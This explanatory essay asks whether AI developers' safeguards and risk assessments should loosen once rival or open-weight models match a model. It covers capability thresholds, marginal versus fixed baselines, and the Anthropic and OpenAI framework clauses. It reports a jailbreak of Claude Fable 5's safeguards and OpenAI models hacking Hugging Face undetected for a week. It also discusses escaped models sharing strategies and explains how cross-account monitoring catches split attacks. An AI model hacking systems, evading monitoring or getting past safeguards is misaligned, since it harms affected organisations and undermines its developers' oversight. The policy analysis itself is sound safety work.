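# How safety assessments of an AI model should change as it stops being the frontier

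## What protects a new AI model, and when does it stop being the frontier?

A frontier model is an AI model that ranks among the most capable in existence at a given date, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. Developers put safeguards around frontier models because the skills that help a programmer or a biologist can also help a criminal. There are three kinds of safeguards. Deployment restrictions limit who may use a model and what it will do for them. Monitoring means watching a released model for misuse or faults and acting on them. Weight security protects the model itself from theft or leakage.

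A developer chooses a model's safeguards around the time of release, when few or no other models can do the same things. Within months other models usually can, and some of them are free to download. The older model hasn't changed, and its safeguards still burden the developer and honest users, so it is fair to ask whether all of those safeguards are still doing any good.

### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

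A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, whose values are set by training. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model or alter it by training it further. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in May 2025 that it guards the weights because someone who had them could use the model without the company's deployment protections.

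A closed model's weights stay on company servers, and people can use it only through a website, app or programming interface offered by the developer or its partners. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Anthropic can screen requests to its closed models and shut down an abuser's account, whereas a downloaded model comes with no such filters and can't be taken back. Open-weight models also attract researchers and businesses, who can run them on their own machines, retrain them, and usually pay less.

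In October 2026 the eight highest-ranked models on the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis were all closed, but open models trailed by only a few months. This kind of delay, between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it appears in a more widely available one, is called the diffusion lag.

### What the safeguards do and what they cost

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is a good example of deployment restrictions. Anthropic placed classifiers in front of it, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a request seems to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. The same happens when someone appears to be harvesting answers to train a competing model. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions included any such switch. Anthropic gave a small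 group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model with the cyber limits lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. This is an example of trusted access, which means looser restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic was still using this arrangement in November, when it offered Fable to everyone and Mythos to organisations that apply through a verification programme (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

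The safeguards affect only five percent of sessions, but the burden falls very unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would catch many harmless ones. A retrained classifier cut the biology switches by about 85% in August, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use the model for research. The company preferred this to holding back the whole model for weeks or months while the filters improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came with a similar warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, including long-running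 work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. A filter that looks at one exchange at a time will miss an attacker who splits a job into many innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Catching that attacker requires keeping records long enough to compare them. So Anthropic requires business customers of its most capable models to let it store their traffic for 30 days, whereas eligible customers of earlier models could arrange for it to store nothing. Banks, hospitals and law firms often work under strict rules about who may see their data, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many of them found the requirement difficult. Its remedy is to let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, at their own expense, while automated systems scan them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention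 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, a system being tested with early customers that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal.

Users don't see the security measures that protect a model's weights. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 such controls for Claude Opus 4, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. A less common control makes use of the file's size. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the computers where the weights are stored, so a thief who has already broken in must either send the file slowly or cause a surge in traffic that the security systems can spot and block. For example, a hypothetical one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to send at ten megabits a second. Most of the burden falls on the developer, which has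 to pay security staff and inconvenience its own engineers.

The other safeguards also cost money. Classifiers need people to build them, and they use computing power on every request they check. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

### How a capability threshold triggers safeguards

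Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, so at least on paper they do not decide all this afresh for each model. The first framework appeared in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that helped to introduce the idea. All twelve policies cover deployment restrictions, eleven cover weight security, and nine define capability thresholds.

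A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. To set one, a developer starts from a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm markedly easier. Anthropic's framework, for instance, had a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and then use it. The developer then tests each new model against the threshold, trying to draw out its full ability so as not to underestimate it. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls this an "if-then" structure and adds a second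 test, in which the developer judges whether the safeguards, once in place, reduce the risk enough to go ahead.

These thresholds rely on uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a baseline state of the world. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in the version METR quotes, compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. A developer that used today's best downloadable model as its baseline could get a very different answer from the same test results.

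GPT-6 Astra is an example of this mechanism. OpenAI's framework has a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development. In August 2026 the company thought that Astra might reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1, after more evaluations, that it did. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that label. The company found that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the consequences included stricter isolation, more monitoring, and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during development.

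Tests do not always show clearly whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out the danger. It reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Removing them for that reason would correct a mistaken estimate of the model and would not depend on what other developers had released in the meantime.

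Three risk domains appear in most frameworks: cyberattack, chemical or biological weapons (developers usually add radiological and nuclear ones), and loss of control. In the first two, the worry is mainly that a person will misuse the model. Loss of control covers cases where the AI system itself acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not learn of it for a week. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused the training of new models for two weeks to add monitoring of its AI agents and isolate its testing environments better. As a model ages, attackers may have less use for it once an equivalent is free to download, but the equivalent does not stop the older model from misbehaving on its own.

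### Four events that people call leaving the frontier

People say that a model is "no longer the frontier" when any of four different things has happened. Its developer may have released a better model. A rival may have matched the original with a closed model that is similarly protected. An open-weight model may have matched it. Or a model that matches the original may have become small or efficient enough to run on cheap hardware.

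A comparable model here means one with about the same ability in the risk domain being assessed. Assessors should judge it without its safeguards if anyone can remove them. General benchmark scores are a poor substitute for testing ability in that domain, because an open-weight model could equal an older closed one at writing software and still be far behind it in virology.

Suppose a developer releases a closed model, A, in January. The dates below are invented.

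| Date | Event | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| January | The developer releases A with full safeguards | Whatever slips past A's safeguards |
| April | The same developer releases a better model, also guarded | Nothing that lowers the value of misusing A |
| June | A rival's closed, guarded model matches A | A second guarded service to try |
| October | An open-weight model matches A | A's abilities with no account, outside filter or developer watching |
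| August of the next year | A matching model runs on an ordinary computer | The same, without renting or buying expensive machines |

By April, A is no longer its developer's best model, but hardly anything has changed for a criminal who wants its abilities. Both A and its successor sit behind filters, and no unguarded source of the same help has appeared. This first step can come quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on August 31 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, so Fable 5 was superseded after twelve weeks. It remains under Anthropic's special data rules. *Covered Models* still lists it beside both successors, and the default rule of 30 days' storage applies to all three.

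The rival's release in June is a less clear case. An attacker can now probe two services and needs to get past the safeguards of only one. This helps the attacker little if the rival's safeguards are as good as A's, but if they are much worse, the rival's model may be of real use to an attacker even though it is closed. We therefore can't conclude much from its release date until someone has tested its safeguards.

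The attacker's position changes most in October. Once they have the weights on their own machine, they can try as often as they like, and no company can close their account. They still need the skill to remove any refusals the developer trained into the model, and enough computing power to run it. A large model may need a rack of specialised chips, which are expensive to buy, and a firm that rents them out might notice what its customer is doing. By the following August, computing power is no longer an obstacle. That change makes little difference to a well-funded group, but it could determine whether a lone amateur can use the model at all.

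The order is not fixed. An open-weight model might match A before any closed rival does, and someone who stole A's weights in February would already have the capabilities that everyone else gets in October. Each risk domain also has its own timeline, because a model that matches A in one domain may not match it in another. Saying that A "left the frontier in April" is therefore little help in deciding what to do about its safeguards, even though it is true.

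### Why an assessment goes out of date

A safety assessment made at release depends on the world around the model as well as the model itself. It includes assumptions, stated or not, about what other tools an attacker could use, which methods of getting past the filters are circulating, and how well the likely victims can defend themselves. These conditions can all change within weeks, even though the model's weights stay the same.

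They can also change for the worse. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day with a stricter classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Five weeks after tightening the model's cyber restrictions, Anthropic loosened another set of restrictions on it with the new biology classifier.

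That loosening in August came from a better filter, not from anything competitors had done. Anthropic could now more reliably tell medical questions from dangerous ones, so it could refuse less without, in its own judgment, revealing more dangerous information. It had taken an earlier and larger step for a similar reason. In April Anthropic had allowed only a limited group of organisations to use its first model of this class, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that a public version followed less than three months later. The company's stated reason was that its safeguards had become strong enough. Relaxing a safeguard because other developers' models have made it pointless needs different evidence.

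In the June episode, Anthropic examined the Amazon report and found that several less capable models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. On that evidence, the bypass's marginal risk was low because it added little to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic argued this publicly but still tightened the filter.

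## Does a model become less risky when others can do the same?

Anthropic was defending a single leak in a single filter when it pointed out that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Applied to a whole model, the same reasoning becomes an argument for taking safeguards down once comparable models exist:

1. People who want to do harm can get this model's dangerous abilities from another model with weaker safeguards or none.
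2. If this model refuses to help them, they will switch to the other one.
3. So the safeguards on this model prevent little harm.
4. They still cost the developer money and still get in the way of honest users.
5. So the developer should relax them.

Hardly anyone disputes that safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic's filters, for example, turned away biologists. Whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere and whether they would bother to switch are factual questions, and the answers could be yes for cyberattacks and no for virology in the same month. If both answers are yes, the safeguards prevent little harm by people who are choosing between models, but they could still prevent harm that arises in other ways.

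*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It therefore proposes matching a model's safeguards to how it compares with the most capable closed models. But it warns that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm the model will do, partly because users can train it further and weaken its protections.

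### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model poses. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, which describes the world without the model. When a comparable model appears elsewhere, the older model can still do everything it could before, so it has not become any safer. However, its safeguards may now make less difference.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates how much of this harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then assesses the evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these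 steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

They also applied the procedure to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open-weight image models let someone with little skill make them of a specific person on a laptop or even a phone. An alternative tool therefore lowers a model's marginal risk only to the extent that it is as effective and easy to use as the model.

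The result for software flaws describes the models of early 2024, so a model like GPT-6 Astra would need a fresh assessment. Kapoor and colleagues also say their procedure is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A marginal risk means little until we know the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and it stays fixed. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it changes every time somebody releases a more capable model.

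Alaga and Chen reviewed the developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used fixed baselines. OpenAI's is the tools of 2021, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a 2023 baseline in mid-2025 for its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account. Other developers compared their models with what was available at the time.

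The choice matters for models such as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

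gpt-oss seems to add very little to what other downloadable models offer, but it gives a novice who would otherwise have only a search engine advice from a model with nearly expert scores. Similar test scores don't guarantee that the marginal risk is zero, and OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risk even though similar models were already out.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows what the argument for relaxing depends on. Suppose there are *n* would-be attackers. Each has a probability *p* of succeeding with a capable, unguarded model and a lower probability *q* without one. A share *a* of them already know of a comparable unguarded model and can run it.

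While the developer keeps the safeguards up, *na* attackers have the higher chance *p* and the remaining *n*(1 − *a*) have the lower chance *q*. If the developer removes the safeguards, all *n* have the chance *p*. The expected number of extra successes is therefore

*n*(1 − *a*)(*p* − *q*).

The numbers below are invented. They assume 100 would-be attackers, a 2% chance of success with help and a 0.5% chance without.

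| Share who already have a comparable model (*a*) | Expected successes with safeguards | Expected successes without safeguards | Added by relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.925 | 2.0 | 0.075 |

The last column shows the marginal risk against a moving baseline. It falls by a factor of twenty as the comparable model spreads, and the argument for relaxing safeguards relies on this fall. But the second column rises because more attackers are getting help from somewhere. By the time relaxing safeguards looks nearly harmless, the world is already almost four times as dangerous as at the start. In every row, the world without safeguards has 1.5 more successes than a fixed baseline of 0.5.

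The result is also sensitive to small errors in *a*. If the developer believes that 95% of attackers have an alternative but the true figure is 90%, relaxing safeguards adds 0.15 successes, twice the 0.075 the developer expected. The developer also can't measure *a* by counting, because there is no list of would-be attackers.

Whether 0.075 successes is a small number depends on the harm each one causes. Nobody would keep an expensive filter running to prevent 0.075 stolen passwords, but if a success means an epidemic that kills a million people, 0.075 successes amount to 75,000 expected deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly notes that a 5% rise in risk means far more deaths when the cause is heart attacks than when it is shark attacks. A developer who says that relaxing a safeguard adds "only 4%" to the risk has left out the most important information, which is how much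 harm that 4% represents.

The formula also assumes that the safeguards work perfectly until someone removes them. If they stop only half of the attackers who have no alternative, removing them adds half as much risk as the formula gives. Removing safeguards is therefore easier to justify when they work poorly, although the developer could fix them instead.

### What a developer would have to find out

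In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London research nonprofit, examine the version of the argument in which a developer lowers its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. They accept that marginal risk is generally sensible to measure but object to using competitors' models as the baseline. By their count, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework allowed for this in some form by October 2025.

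A developer that wants to use the argument must establish three things, and Williams and colleagues think it could easily get each of them wrong. One is that the other model has reached the capability threshold. Developers find this hard to determine even for their own models, as Anthropic's uncertainty over Claude Opus 4 showed. For a competitor's model, they may have to rely on published scores, which can come from different tests or overstate the model's capabilities.

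The developer must also show that the other model's safeguards are weaker. A competitor may keep some of its safeguards secret, and an outsider won't find them all by watching how the model behaves. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

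Then the developer must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. To do that, it must define "meaningfully" and estimate how far it could lower each safeguard before the total risk exceeded the limit. Williams and colleagues note that the companies' frameworks don't explain how they would do this. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate a rival's model and underrate the rival's safeguards.

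These difficulties are smaller when the comparable model is open-weight. The developer can download it, remove its refusals and run the same tests on both models without having to guess at hidden filters. This is a good reason to treat an open-weight release as much better evidence than a rival's announcement of a closed model. However, the tests don't show whether attackers would use the open-weight model.

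For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk to stay the same:

- **Awareness.** The attackers must know that the other model exists and can help them. They may not, since developers don't always publish what their models can do in dangerous domains. An attacker might well use a famous model in preference to an obscure one that would serve better.
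- **Low switching costs.** The attackers must be able to change models without much trouble. This is probably true in most cases, but moving from a closed service to an open-weight model can require computing power and some technical skill.
- **No benefit from combining models.** Two unguarded models together must be no more useful to an attacker than one of them alone.

Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. In the formula, *a* depends on both awareness and switching costs. An open-weight model can match the older one on every test while *a* stays low, because the people concerned have never heard of it or can't get it to run. So *a* will usually rise some time after a comparable model's release, as cheaper versions and instructions spread, and a developer can't tell from the release date alone when it is safe to relax precautions.

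If attackers gain from combining models, the formula needs another term. Suppose that having both models raises the chance of success from *p* to *r*. Relaxing the safeguards then also helps the people who already had an alternative, which adds *na*(*r* − *p*) expected successes. With an invented value of 2.5% for *r* and *a* at 0.95, this term is 0.475, more than six times the 0.075 in the table. The term grows with *a*, so the spread of comparable models would make relaxing the safeguards more dangerous. In practice, the size of the effect depends on how different the models are. Two models with the same strengths and weaknesses would add little to each other, but models with the same test score may still fail on different steps of a task.

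### Accidents and loss of control

An unsafe rival model does not make a developer's own model less likely to harm its customers by accident. The argument for relaxing safety assessments assumes an attacker who could get help from another model, but accidents happen to people who are not looking for a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of a model that offers bad health advice or assists a suicide attempt.

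Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two services have ten million users each, and that weak safeguards lead to serious harm for one user in a million every year. If one service has weak safeguards, they harm ten people a year, and if the other weakens its safeguards too, the total rises to twenty. The total would stay the same only if the second service's change exposed no more people, for instance because its new users all came from the first.

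Accident risk may well fall as a model ages, because customers move to its successor. That could justify spending less on some safeguards, but the developer would have to demonstrate the drop in risk with its own usage figures, not by pointing to a comparable model elsewhere.

The argument that a model is less risky when others can do the same applies even less well to loss of control. If one weakly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second with the same, independent chance raises the chance of at least one disaster to 1.99%, and ten such models raise it to about 9.6%. The chances are probably not independent, since developers use similar methods and their models may share faults, so each extra model probably adds less risk than this. But Williams and colleagues point out that several escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies.

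The baseline for measuring marginal risk is also unclear for some dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the marginal risk of misuse by working out how often an attack would succeed without language models and then adding them to the scenario. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline, because without the AI system there is nothing to lose control of. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly recommends using marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for ones it creates. A developer could therefore have good reason to loosen an old model's filter on cybersecurity questions but still have no reason to stop monitoring it for signs that it is acting against instructions.

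### How standards could erode

The argument so far covers one decision by one developer. If every developer reasons the same way, the baseline depends on what they all do.

Suppose one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards. A second company finds that, with that model available, its own stricter rules prevent little extra harm, so it relaxes them. A third can now cite two weakly guarded models. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", because the least responsible company ends up setting the standard for the industry. They think it could happen quickly, since a company that keeps strict safeguards may lose business to those that don't. Companies may even relax their safeguards before the first bad release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the possibility that developers would count the risk from models they expect their competitors to release, so that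 each behaves recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developing a leading model costs a great deal while serving one more user costs little, and that fierce competition under such conditions tends to reduce spending on safety. It gives the example of early commercial airlines, some of which cut corners on safety to keep fares low. The report had no direct studies of AI companies' safety spending to draw on, and it acknowledges that companies also have a reason to avoid releasing risky models, because doing so can lose them their users' trust.

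Standards can also slip when no company is reckless. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for cases where each new model adds too little risk to cross any limit, but the small additions compound. If ten developers each make one decision a month that raises the total risk by 1%, the total rises by about 10% in the first month and more than triples within a year.

A moving baseline makes the total increase in risk hard to notice, because each increase becomes part of the baseline for the next. It also rewards small steps, since a developer whose rules allow a 2% increase per release could reach 6% in three releases without breaking them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects in particular to developers who judge each open-weight release against their own previous one, which it calls a slippery slope. The problem is worse for open-weight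 models because a developer can't take them back if it notices that the total has grown too large.

Whether either kind of erosion happens depends on how many developers use a moving baseline and whether anyone tracks the total.

### The case against a fixed baseline

Requiring every developer to measure against 2023 forever, as someone worried about erosion might want, could keep safeguards in place after they stop reducing misuse. If every would-be attacker already has an unguarded equivalent and gains nothing from a second model, then *a* equals 1 in the formula and relaxing the safeguards adds no successful attacks. Keeping them would still block biologists, slow down programmers and require banks to keep records, without reducing misuse. Some of the developer's users may leave for a competitor whose model also has weaker protection against accidents.

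The Frontier Model Forum makes the commercial version of this objection. A developer with a fixed standard could fall behind others that proceed with weaker safeguards, and might not be able to sustain the standard unless the whole industry shared it. The Forum's members are the large developers, so they have an interest in the answer, but the point is reasonable. The Forum adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a baseline fixed in 2023 would not reflect those changes.

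Other industries also accept comparisons with what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That standard gets stricter as good practice improves, whereas a careless release loosens a standard based on the weakest competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

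Some industries have absolute limits as well. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers have no comparable figure. Catastrophes involving AI are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so developers have little evidence from which to calculate a model's absolute risk. Marginal risk is appealing in large part because a developer can compare two models on the same test without knowing how likely either is to cause a disaster.

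The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a middle position in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It used marginal risk so that the government would not restrict these models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that this does not make it wise to release an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. The two statements are compatible because fairness between companies is a reason to treat similar models alike, which a regulator could do by tightening the rules for all of them.

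Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who died of cancer after a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the fatal disease. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine, so by that reasoning the marginal harm from every mine is zero. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable. A developer that had recognised a danger, guarded against it and then removed the safeguards because of a competitor might be in a particularly weak position, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

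Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They do not ask developers to give up moving baselines. A developer could publish both comparisons. In the last row of the table, the moving baseline gives 0.075 extra successes and the fixed baseline gives 1.5. The smaller number is the right one for deciding whether this model's safeguards still prevent much misuse. The larger number matters more to a government, because it can act on all the models at once.

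## What do company policies and laws say about lowering safeguards?

Williams and colleagues found that several safety frameworks let a developer weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. The clauses differ a lot, but most take effect when a rival does something, such as releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, regardless of how old the developer's own model is. Legislators face a similar problem when they define a frontier model. If the definition compares models with each other, a model will stop qualifying as others improve, whereas a definition based on how the developer trained the model will still cover it.

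### Anthropic

Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, allowed Anthropic to lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add only a little to the danger. It promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

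Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has one list of what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and a stricter list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to commit to the stricter list unilaterally. It fears that if careful developers stop to build protections while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. The old policy allowed an exception if a rival was reckless, whereas the new one makes the stricter list only a recommendation because there could be such a rival.

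Protections against biological and chemical weapons are on the first list. Anthropic promises to keep the safeguards it built for models that reach its threshold for such weapons. These include classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for people who report ways past the filters. Anthropic may change the details but says it will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time". The promise has no exception for a model that others have matched, so on a plain reading Claude Fable 5 keeps this protection for as long as Anthropic offers it, even if an equivalent becomes free to download. The looser biology filter of August 2026 fits the promise if the new classifier stops dangerous requests as well as the old one did.

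Anthropic could drop the promise by changing the policy. Its board can approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, and Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. It must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences, so it could not drop the promise secretly.

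Other safeguards come under a more flexible procedure. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all the models it offers to the public and some it uses only internally. Anthropic therefore keeps assessing an old model for as long as it is on sale, although it may analyse similar models together. The report must describe the safeguards on each model and the absolute risk that remains. It must also explain noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report and how they affected the overall level of risk. If Anthropic removes a filter from an old model, for example, it should disclose this in the next report.

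Extra rules apply when the company leans on marginal risk. Suppose Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. It must then address four further matters in the report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
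- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits come from keeping its existing models available or building better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Normally, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy (the Responsible Scaling Officer) make the decision, and the board and trust learn of it afterwards.

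These terms are stricter than those of May 2025, but Anthropic itself judges whether they apply. It decides whether the industry-wide risk is high, and whether an argument played a major role or a lesser one. A company that considered the industry-wide risk moderate could rely on its rivals' models without making any of the four disclosures.

An appendix comes closer to a rule about leaving the frontier. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

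If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic must match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. If one of them is careless, neither duty to delay applies. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, so losing its lead removes an obligation but doesn't commit it to going ahead. It also commits to making a significant effort to catch up when a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost.

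### OpenAI

The equivalent in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a section headed "Marginal risk", which applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, provided the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

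Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, because the rival must also have neglected its safeguards. In the invented history of model A, neither the developer's own successor in April nor the well-guarded rival in June would trigger the clause. The open-weight model in October would, if it had reached the threshold.

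An open-weight release also makes it very easy for OpenAI to meet the condition that it stay more protective than the other developer. Once people can run a model privately and strip out its refusals, almost any filter on a closed model is more protective. The condition does limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a rival whose closed service has mediocre filters. If the rival's model is downloadable, nearly all the restraint has to come from the judgment that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and the framework doesn't define "meaningfully".

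A second difficulty is that the clause allows OpenAI to adjust safeguards for an area of capability, such as cybersecurity, without distinguishing between old and new models in that area. Suppose a downloadable model has just crossed the High threshold, and OpenAI offers an old model at the same level and a new one far above it. There may be a good case for relaxing the old model's safeguards, while the new model still gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. A careful reading of the overall-risk condition would treat the two models separately, but a rule written for ageing models would do so explicitly.

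OpenAI also considers rival models separately, when its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the planned safeguards for a release are sufficient. One factor the group considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates from rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and from public evidence of how those companies guard them. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to this step. OpenAI could in principle accept somewhat weaker safeguards on a new release because similar models were already out, without describing or announcing the decision as an adjustment for marginal risk.

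The thresholds mostly stay fixed. The biology threshold uses the 2021 baseline, so improvements in other AI models can't bring a model back below it. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research likewise uses OpenAI's researchers in 2024 as its baseline. In cybersecurity, High capability means removing "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, but the framework gives no year for "existing". Someone could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once a free model has removed it. That argument would be weak if OpenAI means the bottlenecks that existed before frontier AI, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

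OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before it had a model with Critical capability. In August 2026, as GPT-6 Astra approached that level, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The clause on marginal risk covers Critical models as well as High ones, so the rewrite could affect how far OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival at the Critical level.

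Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer one has a lower threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The older one defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

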